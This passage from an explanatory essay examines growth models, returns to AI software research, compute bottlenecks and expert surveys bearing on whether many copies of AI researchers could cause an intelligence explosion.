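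Running speed is further behind. Epoch AI uses a rate of about eight tokens per second for human thought, so 30 times human speed is 250 tokens per second and 50 times is more than 400. In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch found GPT-5.5 writing 30 to 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 to 60. These rates are four to seven times human speed. A premium service 2.5 times as fast, like the one Anthropic sold for Opus 4.6, would bring Opus 4.7 to about 13 times human speed. Smaller batches would increase speed further but reduce the number of agents that could run.

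The largest difference is in what each copy can do alone. Agent-3 programs as well as the best people in the field and needs little help, whereas OpenAI's researchers still had to step in during most of the longer tasks that its agents completed. If that remained true, running 200,000 agents would mainly create a long backlog of work for people to check.

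## What growth models and expert forecasts say about the effect of copying

Growth models help assess whether copies that do AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, which arguments about copying alone cannot settle. The models express the feedback loop in equations, making it easier to see which factors determine whether progress accelerates or slows down.

### The speed explosion

The simplest of these models is the speed explosion, in which digital researchers design ever faster computers to run on. It does not involve copying. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time has a limit:

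2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Speed would pass every finite level within four years. If each generation of designers were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would too. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still come close to their physical limits fairly quickly.

The finite limit disappears if each generation of chips also needs a factory that takes a fixed time b to build:

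time for n generations = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n × b

Total design time never exceeds four years, but total construction time grows with each generation. If each factory takes two years to build, ten generations take about 24 years. Design soon takes almost no time, and speed then doubles about every two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. Since the first doubling takes four years, the designers' faster thinking can at most halve the doubling time. Even a fixed step of one day would remove the four-year limit, but speed would then double every day, so the practical effect depends on how long the slowest step takes.

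Chalmers notes that Solomonoff also considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. Copying makes such a population possible, and it can produce accelerating growth even if no individual copy thinks faster.

### Why copying gives increasing returns

A developer can train a model once and then run many copies of it. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many" and argues that it gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the computing power more than doubles the output. This is because the developer can use the extra chips both to run more copies and to train a better model, which improves every copy. People get a similar benefit from research, since an invention makes everyone more productive, but they can't copy their best worker.

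The size of the effect follows from two assumptions. Let T be the computation spent on training, I the computation spent on inference, and f(T, I) the output.

1. With the same model, twice as much inference gives twice the output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
2. Training and inference can replace each other. Dividing training computation by any number x leaves output unchanged if inference computation rises by a factor of xᶜ, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ).

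The second assumption reflects what developers already do. They can train a small model for longer so that it needs less computation to run, or they can train less and let the model reason for longer before it answers. The constant c measures how much extra training reduces the inference needed. If c is 1, a model trained with ten times as much computation does the same work with a tenth of the inference.

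Since x can be any number, set it equal to T. The second assumption then gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ), and the first turns this into:

output = constant × I × Tᶜ

Doubling both kinds of computation multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ. Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, which would make output rise fourfold. If c were 0, better training would add nothing, and output would only double because twice the chips would run twice as many copies.

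Training and inference compute can be traded for each other only within limits, usually a few factors of ten. Epoch shows that returns still increase even if the trade works only while the ratio of training to inference compute stays within a fixed range. They cannot increase forever, because every task requires a minimum amount of compute (no model can write an original token with less than about one FLOP). The assumption that doubling inference compute doubles output suits separate contracts, but teams of agents sharing one job have fallen well short of it. Even with separate jobs, the value of the work may not double, because prices fall as supply grows.

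### An economy that makes its own chips

Epoch then supposes that AI systems can make chips, and that the economy puts everything it produces into making more of them. Let K be the stock of chips and q the share used for training. With suitable units, the economy follows two equations:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × Tᶜ

dT/dt = q × K

The first gives the rate at which the economy adds chips, and the second the rate at which it adds training computation. Take c = 1, use half the chips for training, and start both stocks at 1. The equations become dK/dt = KT/2 and dT/dt = K/2. Dividing one by the other gives dK/dT = T, so K = (T² + 1)/2. Putting this back into the second equation gives:

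dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4

The solution is T = tan(t/4 + π/4). The tangent goes to infinity when its angle reaches π/2, so the number of chips becomes infinite at t = π, or after about 3.14 units of time.

With c = 0, the first equation is just dK/dt = K/2. The stock of chips then grows exponentially and never becomes infinite.

| Time | Chips if c = 1 | Chips if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
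| 2 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 399 | 4.5 |
| 3.1 | 4,625 | 4.7 |
| 3.14159… (π) | infinite | 4.8 |

The two economies look much alike for the first third of the time, so they would be hard to tell apart from early data. If the economy without better training doubles its chips every two years, one unit of time is about 1.44 years, and the one with better training diverges after four and a half years.

Epoch calls this a toy model and says many of its assumptions are unrealistic. The model assumes that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, that chips never wear out, and that the economy needs no other capital, such as power stations or mines. It also leaves out the time it takes to build a chip. With any fixed delay, the number of chips finished today depends on the finite number the economy had at some earlier date, so it must be finite too. Growth could still be faster than exponential,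 but it would not reach infinity on any date. A limit on how much training helps would slow growth further. If models stopped improving once T reached 10, the economy would return to exponential growth, though ten times as fast as with c = 0.

The model is a good reason to think that copying tends to make growth accelerate, but not a reason to expect this by any particular date, because the timing depends on how quickly factories can turn output into chips.

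### Progress from software alone

Chip factories would not delay the feedback loop if AI systems improved only their own software. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that AI can do all AI research and that the stock of chips then stays fixed. Better software can still double the number of copies those chips run.

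They explain the loop with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, then four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half. When each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the times for the whole series of doublings add up to eight months, just as the generations of the speed explosion add up to four years. New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

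Eth and Davidson sum this up in one number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. If the copies work in parallel without getting in each other's way, then:

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes a month and r is 3, the second takes 19 days and the third takes 12. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Even then, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, so progress can be very fast for a while without accelerating.

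### How fast Forethought expects it to be

In a second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how large the acceleration would be. They start with AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much mental work, but they expect software to improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as it has recently, with a median of 8.

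The estimate is much lower than 900 partly because researchers also need chips for experiments. The calculation treats mental work and chips as equally important, so 30 times as much mental work multiplies progress by only √30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other's results. In this calculation, running the researchers faster therefore helps about twice as much as copying them. Having 30 times as many researchers, each running 30 times as fast, makes progress about 15 times as fast. Other methods, mainly surveys of AI researchers, give between 5 and 28 times.

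Whether progress then accelerates depends on r. To estimate r, Davidson and Houlden start with a measurement from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the research population doubled, and adjust that figure in several steps.

| What the estimate takes into account | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
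| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains | 4 |
| Researchers get no additional chips for experiments | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a direct measurement, and the adjustments are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and estimate about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

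The acceleration also has to end. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ FLOP. Algorithms as efficient as the brain would then need 10,000 times less compute. They guess that better data and algorithms could go far beyond the brain's efficiency, and put the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten. At recent rates, each factor of ten takes about a year. In their model, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit.

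From these ranges they calculate the chance of fitting several years of AI progress into a short period:

| Amount of progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

With every input at its median, their formula gives 11 days for the first doubling of software and about 3% less for the next. Progress is 16% faster by the ninth doubling than at the start, then slows. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times a year recently. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this amounts to a little over three years of overall progress at the recent pace. Nearly all of the speed comes from the initial jump in labour rather than from the feedback loop. Ten years of progress in one requires r to start well above the median and the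 limits to be far away.

Accounting for training time does not change these results much. New models have to train faster as progress speeds up, and developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Including this in the calculation changes the chance of three years' progress in one year by about one percentage point. Davidson and Houlden call their whole analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't trust its exact numbers.

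### Whether copies would run out of experiments

The results depend heavily on how easily mental work can replace chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra mental work is useless without more chips, just as extra drivers are useless without more cars. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of 1, at which extra researchers always help, but each adds less than the one before.

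Suppose that a company suddenly has 900 times as much mental work and the same number of chips, and that both inputs start out equally important. The effect on total research effort, before any loss from working in parallel, is:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of copies could more than double the effort. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their first model gave about 2.6, which would allow copies to speed up research a great deal. Their second model assumed that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and gave roughly zero. They could not tell from the data which model was right.

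Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each year. Some evidence suggests that researchers can work around a shortage of chips, too. *AI 2027* reports that AI researchers expected to make progress only about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. But those were guesses about losing chips. Researchers with a tenth of the chips could drop their least useful experiments, whereas 900 times as many researchers sharing the same chips would have to find useful work that needs hardly any experiments.

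A fixed stock of chips could also slow progress by making new algorithms less useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has improved training efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new algorithms pay off only in ever larger runs, copies that keep finding them would gain little until their owner had more chips. But this pattern may have arisen because researchers expected to have bigger computers and looked for algorithms to suit them. They might find different ones if computers stopped growing.

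### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence and help to improve itself, but he doubts that its growth could keep accelerating until machines are many times more intelligent than people. He compares this growth to that of the human population, which accelerated for much of the twentieth century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the population that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and the United Nations expects the population to level off.

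Thorstad argues that the claim is extraordinary and so needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Ideas get harder to find. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved medicines in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck, such as the time needed to mine materials or build factories, is enough to hold up the whole process. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and each new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

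Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's argument that designers who are 10% more intelligent would produce systems at least 10% more intelligent than the last. In support of it, Chalmers argues that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about later stages. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

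Forethought's models already account for ideas getting harder to find, so that point, though correct, does not rule out acceleration. One of Thorstad's own examples is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. Keeping it up took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. That is about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times, which corresponds to an r of about 5. A loop in which transistors did the research could therefore have accelerated strongly, even though each doubling was harder than the last.

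Thorstad's strongest objection may be that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and predictions of how proteins fold. An explosion in intelligence might therefore need even faster growth in computing power.

How serious this is depends on the units used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A player who gains 100 points a year is making linear progress in rating and exponential progress in odds. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. For a feedback loop, the useful measure is how much more research gets done with a better model.

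### Whether the loop can sustain itself today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the loop in this way. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

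The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have been growing an estimated threefold a year, which makes the return 1. Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training computation increases by a factor of 2.7. Assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, a return of 1 means the loop sustains itself only if each extra point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

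The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. At that time, AI had not clearly made engineers faster. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff very probably overestimated their gain, and that research effort rises by less than individual productivity because research also needs chips.

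The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But if Claude only doubles staff productivity, the gain is 4% per point, below both thresholds. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

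A loop that becomes self-sustaining may not stay that way. Suppose the computation needed for training is the sum of two parts, and AI reduces one very quickly but cannot reduce the other. The second part soon makes up almost all of the total, and the acceleration stops. Some parts of the process also have little room for improvement, such as how much of a chip's capacity the code uses. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strongest acceleration in work that a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. AI could then improve very quickly at designing algorithms without improving much at work whose results are harder to judge.

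Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot picks the low fruit quickly but can't reach the rest, adding robots will clear the low branches sooner without getting the high fruit. METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this. By the time of the study, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from an already highly tuned program and contributed only small gains.

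### The acceleration that developers measure

Developers have good evidence that AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the research decisions of Claude models with those of people. Cunningham and colleagues report that models from 2025 did better half the time, and that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

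Use of AI agents can grow in jumps. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents levelled off at around $150 in early summer, then climbed to $600. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers found a more capable model worth spending far more on, as the feedback loop requires. But OpenAI may have got much less than four times as much research for four times the money.

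The use of agents in research grew perhaps a hundredfold and the amount of code eightfold, but the pace of progress has at most roughly doubled. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress, and METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company. Some of that increase probably came from additional chips and staff rather than from AI.

These figures are compatible with Forethought's median estimate of an eightfold speed-up, which applies to AI that can do all of the research. People still direct most of the work today, and the tasks that only they can do limit how much automating the others speeds up research. The figures are evidence against the idea that large numbers of copies are enough to cause an explosion before AI can do nearly all of the research.

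### What experts expect

No one has yet observed AI research without human researchers, so forecasters have to rely partly on judgement. The research project AI Impacts has several times surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its 2016 survey had 352 respondents, about a fifth of those invited. AI Impacts asked how likely this argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

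| Answer | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Opinion had changed little by 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part in the survey. Just over half of those who answered this question gave the argument at least an even chance of being correct.

Another question asked respondents to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. In both 2016 and 2022, the median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Many AI researchers therefore expect a large acceleration eventually but doubt it would come immediately.

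Expert forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain unless many respondents had no settled view.

METR's pilot study from August 2025 asked whether the growth of effective compute, which counts both additional chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median AI expert gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, gave it 8%. Forethought's much higher figure, a 60% chance of three years' progress in one, assumes that AI has already automated AI research and that nobody slows it down. If the experts accepted the 60% and expected a tripling only after full automation, their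 20% would imply a one-in-three chance of automation in time for a tripling by 2029.

Good forecasters can still be badly wrong about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. This is a reason not to treat an 8% chance as negligible, though one surprise does not prove that their other forecasts are too cautious.

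A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Neither forecast estimates how fast progress would be afterwards.

The surveys are good evidence that researchers disagree widely and that many take very fast progress seriously, but weak evidence about how fast progress would be, because the respondents have never seen fully automated research and mostly draw on the same few trends and arguments. Surveying more researchers would measure their opinion more precisely, but it would not show whether r is above or below 1. An experiment suggested by Cunningham and colleagues could tell us more. It would give research teams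 randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down, and measure how much adding agents helps when the number of chips stays the same.
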